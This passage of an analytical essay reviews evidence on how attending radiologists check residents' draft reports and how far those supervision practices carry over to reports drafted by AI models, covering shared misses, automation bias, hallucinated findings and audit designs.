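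Agreement was higher when the first reader was more experienced (correlation 0.33) and lower when the second reader was more experienced (−0.24). It correlated most strongly with the gap in experience between them, falling as the second reader's experience increased relative to the first's (−0.40).

Skill alone doesn't easily explain this. If experienced readers agreed more with everyone because they were more often right, agreement should also have risen with the second reader's experience, and it didn't. Deference is the more natural explanation, but the records don't show whether the second reader looked at the first opinion. The results are also less certain than they would be from 81 independent pairs, because the same 11 people make up all the pairs. De Vries and colleagues found no link between agreement and the rates of recall or cancer detection, but they caution that their data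 don't rule one out.

This evidence is encouraging for the review of residents' drafts, where the more experienced person reads second. Attendings know that the drafter is still in training and have little reason to defer. The evidence is about how reviewers behave, but it comes from qualified screening staff, not attendings and residents.

Sistrom and Deitte's study of neuroimaging reports tried to separate the factors behind attendings' agreement with residents. Their model included:

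- The resident who wrote the preliminary report
- The attending who reviewed it
- The type of scan (CT or MR)
- The part of the body
- The month of the study
- How far the resident had progressed

Every factor in the model except the resident's progress had a statistically significant association with agreement. Attendings differ in how readily they log disagreements, and this may account for much of their influence on agreement, so we can't tell from the model how well any of them checked.

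*What factors affect the discrepancy rate between preliminary resident interpretations* reports that individual residents' agreement rates ranged from about 89% to 99%, but only three residents differed significantly from the one with the lowest rate. The editorial argues that the study was presumably large enough to detect real differences. That is hard to accept, because the three who differed had rates of around 90%, while those with 98% or 99% did not differ significantly, most likely because they had read few scans. Attendings may well have trusted some residents more than others, but the model can't separate that trust from the residents' skill.

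According to the editorial, attendings recorded about three significant disagreements a month throughout the study, even though the number of scans grew, so the rate per scan must have fallen. The drafts may have improved, or busier attendings may have caught or logged a smaller share of the errors. The second would mean a weaker check, but in the department's statistics it would look the same as better drafts.

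Hiding the drafter's name might make reviewers more willing to disagree. *Integration of Peer Review in PACS Results in a Marked Increase* describes a tool that prompted radiologists to review a colleague's earlier report when they opened a scan for comparison. The tool selected cases at random and left out the colleague's name. Radiology Business' *Integrating peer review into PACS helps boost radiologists’ ability to find discrepancies* reports that the average rate of significant discrepancies rose from 0.19% to 0.93% among the 24 radiologists who adopted the tool, while the 14 who didn't adopt it reported none.

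The change affected the reviewers, since nothing suggests their colleagues' reports suddenly got five times worse. But the tool also made reviewing much easier and stopped radiologists from choosing which cases to review, so anonymity may have contributed little. Hiding the names on residents' drafts would also hide their level of training, which attendings might use to decide where to look more closely.

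### Talking through the case

In a joint readout, the attending can notice a weak argument that a confident written report would hide, but can also pick up the trainee's error. According to AuntMinnie, Hawley and colleagues list the trainee's oral report among the things that might sway an attending. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the attending looks at the images before the trainee starts talking.

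The Basel comparison of drafts before and after readout shows that conversation changes a lot of text, but nobody checked how many of the changes corrected errors. No study seems to compare the share of errors attendings catch with and without a joint readout.

In the UK audit, Howlett and colleagues found little evidence that a registrar's discussing the scan with a consultant before issuing the provisional report affected the risk of a discrepancy. Among patients who had no laparotomy, 179 of 887 registrar reports (20%) mentioned such a discussion.

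This is weak evidence that discussion is useless. The auditors knew about a discussion only if the registrar had written it down, so some of the reports in the comparison group probably benefited from one too. Registrars are also more likely to phone a consultant about a difficult scan. If difficult scans normally have twice the error rate of other scans and a discussion halves it, the two groups would have the same rate.

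The numbers are also small. Registrars had a major discrepancy rate of 2.8% in the group without laparotomy, which would mean about five major discrepancies among the 179 discussed reports. If discussion halved that number, the result would be hard to distinguish from chance. Even a clear difference would have shown only that discussion improves the draft, not whether the consultant who reviewed it the next morning caught more of the remaining errors.

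A small survey suggests that residents and attendings talk more when the attending is on site. *The impact of on-site attending radiologist overnight coverage on radiology resident learning* compares residents who started night work before and after their hospital introduced overnight attending coverage. Those who started afterward were more likely to report receiving feedback from the attending and working at a comfortable pace. Only 24 residents responded, and they rated their own experience. More feedback is good for training, but an attending who gives excellent feedback on one error can still miss another.

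### Delay and time spent

A review the next morning can be as thorough as one at midnight, but its corrections are less useful. In the Korean study of patients whom an emergency department had recalled, the odds of admission were 1.65 times as high when the final report took more than nine hours, even after Son and colleagues adjusted for the type of scan, the disease and the seriousness of the finding. The odds of an adverse outcome were the same for early and late reports, but there were only 41 adverse outcomes, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference.

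Adverse outcomes were twice as common when no attending had been on duty in the hospital (7.4% compared with 3.7%), perhaps partly because the patients were sicker at those hours. The study included only patients whose reports had an error that an attending eventually caught, so it measures the effect of correcting errors late and can't show whether delay makes attendings miss more of them.

Research on fatigue is also about the resident's draft. *Increased error rates in preliminary reports issued by radiology residents* and Bruni, Menezes and colleagues (2011) both relate discrepancies to when the resident read the scan, not to how tired the attending was.

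The time an attending spends reviewing a draft should matter more for the catch rate than the delay before the review, but it is harder to measure. *Resident pre-dictation of ED case delay signoff of those reports* (2023) compares emergency scans that attendings read alone overnight with scans that a resident had already dictated a report for. Attendings signed the residents' cases 11 to 49 minutes later than the ones they read alone, depending on the type of scan and the resident's seniority.

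The researchers measured the time from when the technologist finished the scan to when the attending signed the report. That total includes the time the resident took to read the scan and the time the draft waited for the attending, so it doesn't show how many of those extra minutes attendings spent checking.

An attending can sign a report later than they would have working alone, yet spend much less time on the images. In a hypothetical example, an attending working alone needs eight minutes for a CT scan. With a resident on duty, the resident takes 15 minutes, the draft waits for 20, and the attending reviews it in four. The attending signs the report 31 minutes later but spends half as long on the images.

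The same study found that the median time to a final report, across all scans, was seven minutes shorter on nights when a fourth-year resident was working. The researchers, quoted in Radiology Business, offered two explanations: the resident handles other duties while the attending works on other cases, and attendings may sign a well-written resident report faster than they could write their own. The first has no bearing on the quality of the check. The second could mean that attendings save typing time, which is harmless, or that they check a well-written draft less carefully.

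Attendings spend some of their time editing. AuntMinnie's *Can the editing process of residents' preliminary reports be improved?* describes research at Thomas Jefferson University Hospitals, where attendings could choose how much to edit, and notes that they are less productive when they review and edit residents' reports. Much of this editing is probably teaching or tidying up, since most of the edits in the Seattle sample were negligible. An attending who rewrites a clumsy paragraph may spend more time on the report than one who checks every image and changes a single word.

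To separate checking from teaching, a department would have to record how long the attending had the images open, how long they spent editing and how long they talked with the resident. It would then need an independent reading of the same scans to find out whether attendings who spent more time on the images corrected more errors as a result.

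## What changes when the drafter is an AI model

An error in a draft reaches the patient only if the reviewer misses it too. The share of reports that go out wrong is therefore the drafter's error rate multiplied by the reviewer's miss rate on the drafts that contain errors. The reviewer's overall miss rate can be very different, so it is not a reliable substitute, even though it is easier to measure.

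### When both miss the same finding

Suppose a model misses an important finding on 5% of scans, and a radiologist working alone also misses one on 5%. If the misses are unrelated, the radiologist overlooks 5% of the findings that the model overlooked, and the share of scans on which both miss the finding is

$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025 = 0.25\%$$

If the radiologist instead overlooks a third of what the model overlooked, the share missed by both is about 1.7%. That is 167 missed findings in 10,000 scans instead of 25, although neither the model nor the radiologist is less accurate overall.

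Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, argue that hospitals should measure this overlap on their own cases before adopting a model. They give an invented example with 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinician and the model are both wrong in 15 cases, compared with about seven if their errors were unrelated. The clinician is wrong in 20% of the cases the model gets wrong, but in only 8.6% of the others.

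The overlap in the UK audit of abdominal CT was much larger. The provisional report and the addendum were both wrong in 2.5% of cases, about 11 times the 0.22% expected if their errors had been unrelated. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because the UK consultants had the draft in front of them. A correct draft can prevent a reviewer's error and a wrong draft can cause one, and both effects raise the ratio. Amoei and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the overlap twice, once with the clinician and the model working separately and once with the clinician using the model.

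An attending may share fewer errors with a model than with a resident. A long night can tire a resident and an attending, but not a model. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which models' errors resembled each other more than they resembled physicians' errors. But some scans are hard for any reader. Models that draft reports also learn from radiologists' reports, so they may learn to leave out findings that radiologists habitually leave out.

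Studies that count shared misses on images find that AI and human readers miss many of the same lesions. *A Systematic Review* of AI for finding lung nodules on chest X-rays describes one study in which the AI missed 68 nodules that radiologists found, radiologists missed 91 that the AI found, and both missed nodules in another 89 patients. If each of those 89 patients had one nodule, the radiologists missed 57% of the nodules the AI missed. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, the AI failed to locate 13 malignant lesions (4% of the total), and human readers had a median error rate of 62.6% on those 13.

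*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* seems to suggest the opposite. The cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that humans missed. But the researchers chose these 26 cancers because the AI and the humans had disagreed about them, so the sample excludes cancers that both missed.

### How much of the overlap comes from the AI's influence

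A shared miss can mean that the scan was hard or that the draft misled the reviewer, and the UK audit couldn't separate the two. A recent experiment on mammograms can roughly separate them. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the English screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read the same mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the test set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median sensitivity on these was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

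Working alone, they missed 29% of the cancers that the AI missed, but they missed 61% when they could see the AI's output. If both rates applied to a model that misses 5% of findings, the model and its reviewer would both miss 1.5% of all findings because those findings were hard to detect, and the model's influence on the reviewer would raise that to 3.1%.

These numbers come from a small pilot study in which two-thirds of the test cases had cancer, so rates in a hospital may differ. The AI also marked suspicious areas rather than writing a report. But the order of the readings can't easily explain the drop, since any memory of the first round should have helped the readers in the second.

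The results for false alarms were the opposite. On normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The AI gave some of its marks low suspicion scores, which may have reassured the readers.

The pattern is also the reverse of the one in the English screening data, where seeing a human colleague's decision affected false alarms but not missed cancers. One possible reason is that when an AI marks almost anything slightly suspicious, the absence of a mark is stronger evidence against cancer than a colleague's decision not to recall a woman. If a model's written draft is similarly persuasive when it reports nothing abnormal, attendings may be worse at catching a model's omissions than the evidence on residents suggests.

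### The errors that models and residents make

No large study seems to have compared residents' and models' full drafts of the same scans. The best available comparison uses radiologists' original reports instead. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, tested MAIRA-X, a model that Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic developed to draft chest X-ray reports. Nine radiologists, three per report, rated reports on 600 patients without knowing which ones the model had written.

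| Share of reports with at least one | Original reports | Model's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Critical error confirmed by three senior radiologists | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| Error in an existing sentence | 11.0% | 12.3% |

Sharma and colleagues call the critical error rates comparable, which understates the difference. The model's rate was about 1.5 times as high in the first review and 2.6 times as high after the senior radiologists discarded the doubtful errors.

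The model's largest disadvantage was in omissions. Most of the serious errors by registrars in Nottingham were also omissions, so models and trainees share the kind of error that a reviewer is most likely to miss. In the MAIRA-X study, more than 80% of the errors and omissions that reviewers flagged were flagged by only one of the three. Many of these were probably matters of opinion, but the result gives reason to doubt that a single radiologist checking a draft at the end of a shift would reliably catch its errors.

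Two studies of fracture software compare models with residents. In *A Prospective Approach to Integration of AI Fracture Detection Software in Radiographs*, residents found 84.7% of fractures and the AI found 86.9%, but the AI raised false alarms on 15.3% of cases without a fracture, compared with 2.9% for the residents. In *AI-based detection and classification of distal radius fractures using low-effort data labeling*, an algorithm was about as good as residents at detecting broken wrists. It was much worse at judging whether the break extended into the joint, with an AUC of 0.65 compared with 0.90. Both programs are older than the current report-writing models, which may do better, but they illustrate a difference that matters to a reviewer. A resident who can find a subtle fracture can usually also describe it, while a model may be excellent at one task and poor at the other.

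Residents' reports offer less precedent for invented findings, because a resident might overcall a shadow but is unlikely to cite a scan that nobody provided. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) gives examples such as anatomical structures that aren't in the image and fluid around the lungs on normal chest X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study* shows a draft that mentioned a CT scan, although the model had received only an X-ray. The draft also suggested a collapsed lung that none of the three reference radiologists saw.

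The same draft correctly reported a broken collarbone that the radiologist's report had left out. An attending who noticed the imaginary CT scan would have good reason to distrust the draft, and might delete the fracture finding along with the fabrications.

Many invented findings may be harmless. In *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted errors in reports and asked radiologists to find and grade them. They intended every error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings insignificant. An added finding is often benign, unlike an omission that hides a disease. However, an invented collapsed lung could lead to an unnecessary chest tube.

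The precedent of resident review applies more directly to errors that confuse left and right. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* warns that such an error in a model's report could lead to a procedure on the wrong side of the chest. But *RadCLARE* lists these errors as common in radiology reports generally, and "left" and "right" were among the words that attendings in Basel changed most. The check is the same for either drafter and only works if the reviewer looks at the image.

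### Do reviewers trust a machine more or less?

Researchers can test this by giving people the same advice under different labels. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) ran an early experiment of this kind with radiologists in *Do as AI say*. They asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays, each with written advice that was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

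Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI. The label did not significantly affect their diagnostic accuracy, and wrong advice misled them under either label. About 28% of the radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice, and about 28% got both cases wrong.

This is some evidence that reviewers would treat an AI draft much like a human one, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the label's effect on the odds of a correct diagnosis runs from a 14% reduction to slightly more than a doubling. The human label was also "experienced radiologist", not "resident", so participants didn't have the reason for skepticism that attendings have when they know a resident has less training than they do.

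Later experiments give mixed results. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, where all the advice was correct, physicians rated it higher when it was labeled as coming from AI. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that AI suggestions significantly changed the drug doses that 86 intensive care doctors chose, while information about other doctors' doses did not. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reviews this literature and describes the effect of the source as unsettled.

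In a newer study that used real AI readings, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after a first reading by either an AI or another radiologist. The researchers randomly chose whether to tell them which had read first. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds that the second reader reached the right decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first.

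Second readers may have corrected the AI's errors more often because those errors were easier to spot, rather than out of skepticism toward machines. Most of the difference came from correcting false alarms, and second readers rejected 63% of the AI's marks on large benign calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses. Sossavi and colleagues also report that revealing the first reader's identity raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. In the abstract, they attribute the increase to knowing that the reader was an AI, but in the results section they attribute it to knowing the reader's identity in general. Both rates are hard to reconcile with the paper's counts, in which second readers corrected 213 of 446 wrong first readings (48%).

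Those counts, which combine human and AI first readers, again show that omissions are harder to catch than false alarms. Second readers removed 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (38%). They also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader, an AI in every case, had correctly marked. They knew the first reader was an AI in seven of those 13 cases, so that knowledge doesn't seem to explain the dismissals.

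In routine screening, too, radiologists may discount an AI's correct findings. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* covers a Swedish trial in which a panel discussed mammograms that an AI or a radiologist had flagged. The panel recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, and 22% of those recalled had cancer. It recalled 14.2% of the women flagged only by a single radiologist, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. The panel therefore found about 10 cancers per 1,000 women flagged only by the AI and five per 1,000 flagged only by a single radiologist, despite recalling the AI-flagged women a third as often. The panel may have distrusted the AI, or the AI may have detected signs too faint for radiologists to see.

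Distrust of this sort would help an attending remove invented findings, but it would also lead them to remove some real ones. It would help much less with omissions, because an omitted finding leaves no statement in the draft to distrust.

Seniority doesn't fully protect reviewers from AI errors either. *Source-Dependent Deference* describes an experiment in which AI gave 27 radiologists the wrong category for 12 of 40 mammograms. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the very experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Training may not solve the problem. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which wrong advice from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though they had completed 20 hours of training on AI.

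### What the attending knows about the drafter

An attending usually knows which resident wrote a draft, how far along in training they are, and what they tend to get wrong. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* describes interviews in which pathologists valued knowing this kind of thing about colleagues and wanted the same familiarity with an AI.

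Hospitals can measure a model's discrepancy rate far more precisely than a resident's. In a simulation, chance alone caused the average resident's discrepancy rate on chest CT to vary with a standard deviation of 1.67 percentage points. For a model with the same underlying rate and 20,000 drafts, the standard deviation would be 0.12 points. A department could therefore get a reasonable estimate for each type of scan, which it could never do for a single resident. But a large sample doesn't correct for errors that attendings fail to catch or log, so even a very precise estimate could be much too low.

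A resident can also answer questions about a draft, and may admit to having guessed. A hospital could let radiologists question a model too, but if an attending states an opinion first, the model may repeat it instead of giving an independent answer. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases, in which a model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, and 3% of the time when it answered first.

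Residents sometimes signal doubt through hesitant or clumsy writing, which can warn the attending to look again. A model, however, can describe an invented finding as fluently as a real one. *Exploring the Role of AI in Enhancing Nuclear Medicine Report Impressions* (Khatami, Abbaspour-Raddakheli and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 report conclusions written by trainees with 100 written by ChatGPT-4o. Raters judged 92% of the model's conclusions correct and 91% of the trainees', and gave the model a higher average score for certainty (4.23 compared with 3.69 out of 5). But the model worked from findings that trainees had written, and the raters didn't see the images, which weakens the evidence that models sound more certain than trainees.

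A conclusion without a certainty term scored zero, and the trainees used such terms less often than the model (81% compared with 94%). Among conclusions that had one, the average scores work out to about 4.5 for the model and 4.6 for the trainees. The researchers had also instructed the model to use a list of certainty terms, so the study provides little evidence of how it would write without that list.

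A model can report its uncertainty as a number, which may be more useful than a hedge in the text. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch study in which the AI was less accurate on mammograms it scored as uncertain (AUC 0.87) than on the others (0.96). Radiologists also made more mistakes on the uncertain scans. The model's warnings would therefore tend to appear on the scans where one reviewer is least likely to be enough. Warnings can also make people too cautious. Pharmacists who saw an AI's uncertainty were more likely to reject a correctly filled prescription, even when the AI had suggested accepting it.

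A resident whose draft is corrected should make the mistake less often, which gives the attending a reason to explain the correction and to check details that won't affect the current patient. A model generally won't learn from an attending's edits unless its developer collects them and retrains it. Attendings may save time if they no longer have to teach, but they may also check the drafts less closely.

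AI drafting also differs in volume. Residents need time to write each report, which limits how many drafts reach the attending. A model can produce drafts as fast as the scanners produce images, so the only remaining limit is how quickly someone is willing to sign them.

### Which supervision practices carry over

#### Graded independence

A hospital could give a model more independence in stages, as residency programs do with trainees, but the hospital should make that decision separately for each type of scan and finding rather than for the model as a whole. MAIRA-X, for example, did reasonably well on most lines and tubes but did poorly at recognizing misplaced ones, which were rare in its training data.

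Amoei and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals restrict a model to the kinds of cases in which its errors seldom overlap with clinicians' errors. The Dutch study goes further, simulating a system in which the AI decides alone when it is confident and radiologists read the other 61.9% of mammograms. Recall and cancer detection rates hardly changed. But the simulation used old mammograms and a simple decision about whether to recall the woman, so it doesn't establish that a model could safely issue full reports alone.

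A software update can also suddenly change a model's weaknesses, which has no real equivalent in residency. Amoei and colleagues would require a new audit after every material version change, because a model can become more accurate on average while its remaining errors shift toward the cases that clinicians also get wrong. They admit this will be hardest where vendors update often.

#### Discrepancy logs

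Departments can easily keep the same correction logs for AI drafts as for residents' drafts, but the logs will have the same faults. Attendings may log even fewer corrections to a model's draft, since no resident is waiting for feedback. A department can instead use software to compare the stored draft with the final report, as Verdone and colleagues did with residents' drafts.

A fall in logged corrections is easier to interpret when the drafter is a model. A resident may have improved over time, but the same version of a model can't have. If the mix of scans hasn't changed either, the attendings must be catching fewer errors, logging fewer of their corrections or making fewer unnecessary changes, and the department has good reason to find out which.

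#### Outlier thresholds

Departments often judge a resident against other residents, but a hospital may have only one model. The hospital could compare the model with its own residents on the same types of scan, or set an absolute limit. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if it and the clinician are both wrong on the same case more than 1.2 times as often as they would be if their errors were unrelated.

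That limit is too strict to be practical. At the error rates in their example, a model whose errors were unrelated to the clinician's would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Most hospitals can't have experts establish the right answer for 20,000 scans. They would have to pool cases with other hospitals that use the same version of the model, or accept a looser limit.

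#### Sampled re-reading

Independent reading is the practice most worth keeping, because it can reveal errors that the draft and the final report share. In the audit that Amoei and colleagues propose, clinicians record their own reading before they see the model's, and both readings are then checked against an independent standard. A radiology department could apply this by having some radiologists read a random sample of scans without the draft while others review the same scans with it. The difference in their miss rates would show how much the draft influences the reviewer.

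Suppose 5% of a model's drafts are wrong. Re-reading 2,000 of them would find about 100 wrong drafts, enough to estimate the catch rate to within roughly nine percentage points, about as precisely as the UK audit did. That is a lot of work for one department, but it would be needed only once for each version of the model and each broad type of scan. Few residents will ever write 2,000 drafts of one type.

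## What radiologists have done with AI drafts so far

The UK audit of abdominal CT counted the provisional reports that were wrong, how many of them consultants corrected, and the reports that were still wrong afterward. No published study of AI drafts seems to have measured all three. Researchers have mostly recorded how much text radiologists change and how long they take. When researchers do measure accuracy, they usually assess only the signed report, so they can't tell whether the draft was already correct or the radiologist corrected it.

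### How much of the draft radiologists keep

The best-documented deployment is at Northwestern Medicine. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied 23,960 X-rays. Radiologists reported half of them with an AI draft between November 2023 and April 2024, and the same radiologists had reported the other half before they started using drafts. The model is from the 2023 generation and is very small by current standards, with about 211 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each prompt includes the name of the radiologist who will read the X-ray, presumably so that the draft matches their style.

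Radiologists still rewrote much of the AI drafts. Huang and colleagues counted the words that radiologists substituted, added or deleted and divided the total by the number of words in the draft. The median ratio was 0.31 for chest X-rays and 0.63 for other X-rays. By comparison, attendings in Basel changed only about 3% of the words in trainees' preliminary reports.

But the Basel residents had already gone through those cases with an attending. Their unsupervised first attempts are a fairer comparison, and those by first-year residents had a Jaccard similarity of 0.68 to the final report. Suppose a 100-word AI draft has 31 changes and no repeated words. Its similarity to the final report would be 0.53 if every change were a substitution and 0.76 if every change were an addition. Since 0.68 is within that range, Northwestern's radiologists seem to have changed the model's chest drafts roughly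 as much as Basel's attendings changed beginners' drafts. The comparison is only rough because the two hospitals write in different languages and the scans differed.

Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* covers a study that counted whole reports instead of words. Hong and colleagues gave five radiologists draft reports that KARA-CXR, a research model from Kakao Brain, wrote for 756 chest X-rays. The radiologists accepted 54.6% of the drafts without changes at the start and 60.2% by the end. They accepted a larger share of drafts for normal X-rays (68.9%) than for abnormal ones (52.6%).

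Nothing suggests that the model improved during the experiment. The radiologists may have stopped making pointless style changes or started checking less carefully. Hong and colleagues caution that the growing acceptance didn't necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports, and call for studies of how it affects radiologists' decisions.

The share of drafts that radiologists edit is also a poor guide to the share that are wrong, because radiologists want to change each other's reports too. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large study in which raters accepted 70.5% of AI reports on chest X-rays and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* covers another study, in which seven thoracic radiologists found 88.4% of AI reports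 and 89.2% of radiologists' reports acceptable, though the AI reports did worse under a stricter criterion.

### Errors in the drafts

The large study in the systematic review also gives a rough equivalent of a draft error rate. Raters marked a finding as missing in 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports. Both figures are more than double the 7.6% of UK provisional reports with a major discrepancy. The radiologists' figure is nearly as high as the AI's, so the raters probably counted many small omissions that the UK auditors would not have called major.

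Northwestern's published comparison of drafts with final reports is about wording, but the researchers also checked one serious finding. From February to April 2024, they ran a program that searched the model's drafts for 97,651 X-rays for unexpected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) needing urgent attention. Radiologists' final reports contained 33 such cases, and the program had flagged 24 of them. The drafts for the other nine (27%) reported no significant pneumothorax. Radiologists had described eight of the nine as small, suspected or uncertain.

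Only a limited group of radiologists had access to the drafts, so these nine aren't examples of radiologists catching the model's errors. The check also used the final report as the standard, so it couldn't detect anything that both the model and the radiologist missed.

The model was sometimes right when a human wasn't. In one case, a preliminary interpretation missed a large pneumothorax, so the emergency department discharged the patient. It called the patient back six hours later, after an attending reviewed the X-ray. The model had identified the case, but it was running as a test and didn't alert anyone.

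### Whether radiologists caught the errors

An early experiment put known errors into drafts, which should be the simplest way to measure how often readers catch them. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, asked three readers to report 20 chest CT scans. Each reader started from a draft for half the scans and from a standard normal template for the other half. GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, wrote the drafts without using the images, by adding findings from the original radiologist's report to the template. The researchers then had GPT-4 insert one to three errors in half of the cases.

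An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per signed report when readers started from a draft and 0.38 when they started from the template. This works out to eight errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29. The difference was not statistically significant. Acosta and colleagues don't report how many of the planted errors the readers removed.

The published numbers allow a rough lower limit on the share of planted errors that readers caught. About 15 of the 30 drafts would have contained at least one planted error. Even if all eight errors in the signed reports were planted ones that readers had left in, the readers must have removed at least seven of 15, or 47%. If each of those drafts had two planted errors, the lower limit would be 22 of 30, or 73%. But these calculations assume that every planted error was clinically significant. If some were trivial, readers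 could have left them in without affecting the count, and the true catch rate could be below 47%.

The experiment provides limited evidence about attendings because two of the three readers were residents and the software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, correct or not. An invented finding would therefore have stood out on the screen, but an omission would not.

Several members of the team worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, a company that develops drafting software. In 2025 the company studied its own system. For *First Evaluation of AI-Assisted Preliminary Report Drafting in Abdomen–Pelvis CT* (Rajpurkar, Jindal and colleagues, 2025), seven radiologists each read 50 abdominal CT scans, all with at least one acute finding. They switched every five cases between using AI drafts and working without them.

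The researchers compared each reader's conclusions with a consensus of the other readers. Readers reported 63% of the acute findings in the consensus when they had no draft and 86% when they had one. When the consensus was that a condition was absent, readers agreed 98% of the time with a draft and 97% without one.

The improvement is large, and many of the additional findings were probably real. But the consensus wasn't independent of the AI, because on any given scan some of the other readers would have seen its draft too. If several readers accepted a false finding from the draft, it could enter the consensus, and those readers would be scored as correct. The same could happen with an omission if the draft led most readers to overlook something. The score measures agreement, which AI drafts would tend to increase even when they are wrong.

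Readers were also more confident with a draft (2.63 compared with 2.27 on a three-point scale) and found the work less demanding (1.51 compared with 1.94). That is good if the drafts are right, but readers who are more confident and make less effort could also be less likely to notice when a draft is wrong. The study did not test this separately.

According to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*, five radiologists in Hong and colleagues' main experiment read 758 chest X-rays in late 2023, first without AI and then with drafts by a model called AIRead. With the drafts, their sensitivity rose from 84.3% to 90.8% for abnormalities in the outline of the mediastinum (the central part of the chest) and from 77.7% to 87.4% for pleural lesions, which affect the lining of the lungs. The researchers didn't vary the order of the two sessions, so practice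 may explain part of the gain. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* notes that the corresponding author disclosed working for the model's developer.

Higher average sensitivity doesn't mean that radiologists caught the draft's omissions. The following invented numbers, chosen to resemble the first result, show why:

| Abnormalities | Total | Found without a draft | Found with a draft |
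|---|---|---|---|
| Included in the draft | 90 | 78 | 88 |
| Omitted from the draft | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| All | 100 | 84 | 91 |

Here the radiologists find more abnormalities overall, but the share of omissions they catch falls from 60% to 30%. The English mammography experiment found a similar drop for cancers the AI had missed. To find out whether this happens with written drafts, researchers would have to report results separately for cases where the draft was wrong.

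The five radiologists also responded differently to the same drafts. One was skeptical of them throughout and took longer with AI than without it, while the others tended to accept them. A single catch rate for all five would hide this difference.

### Errors in the signed reports

The best evidence on final reports from ordinary practice comes from Northwestern. Radiologists reviewed 800 signed reports, half of them written with an AI draft, without knowing which were which. They scored each one from 1 (disagreed with most of the report) to 4 (all findings appropriately reported). Huang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy, and no difference in omissions or extraneous content.

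This makes a large drop in quality unlikely, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed. If 3% of reports written without a draft and 5% of those written with one had a critical error, a simple comparison of 400 reports from each group would miss the difference about 70% of the time.

The researchers also counted addenda that corrected errors after signing, and found 16 among the 11,980 reports without drafts (0.13%) and 17 among the 11,980 with them (0.14%). With so few addenda, the true rate with drafts could be anywhere from about half to twice the rate without them. The count also misses errors that nobody noticed, as a discrepancy log does.

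Northwestern later extended AI drafting to CT. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025) describes results from 52,230 scans, with the drafts in use between January and April 2025. The addendum rate again did not differ with and without drafts. The deployment is newer and the scans are harder, but the result has the same limitation.

Taken at face value, the Northwestern results suggest that radiologists who review a draft produce reports about as accurate as those they write alone. The UK audit found much the same for consultants. But we can't tell how much of the accuracy at Northwestern came from the draft and how much from the radiologist's review. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't directly compare an edited draft with an independent report on the same X-ray, and suggest that double reading could help.

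### How long radiologists look at a normal draft

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, a prospective study of chest X-rays in real-world practice, found that the median time to produce a report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds with AI drafts. For normal X-rays it fell to 12 seconds, and a quarter of those reports took eight seconds or less.

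That speed doesn't prove that the radiologists were careless. Much of the original two minutes may have been dictation. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which radiologists working without AI took an average of only 13.1 seconds to read the X-rays that the AI classified as normal.

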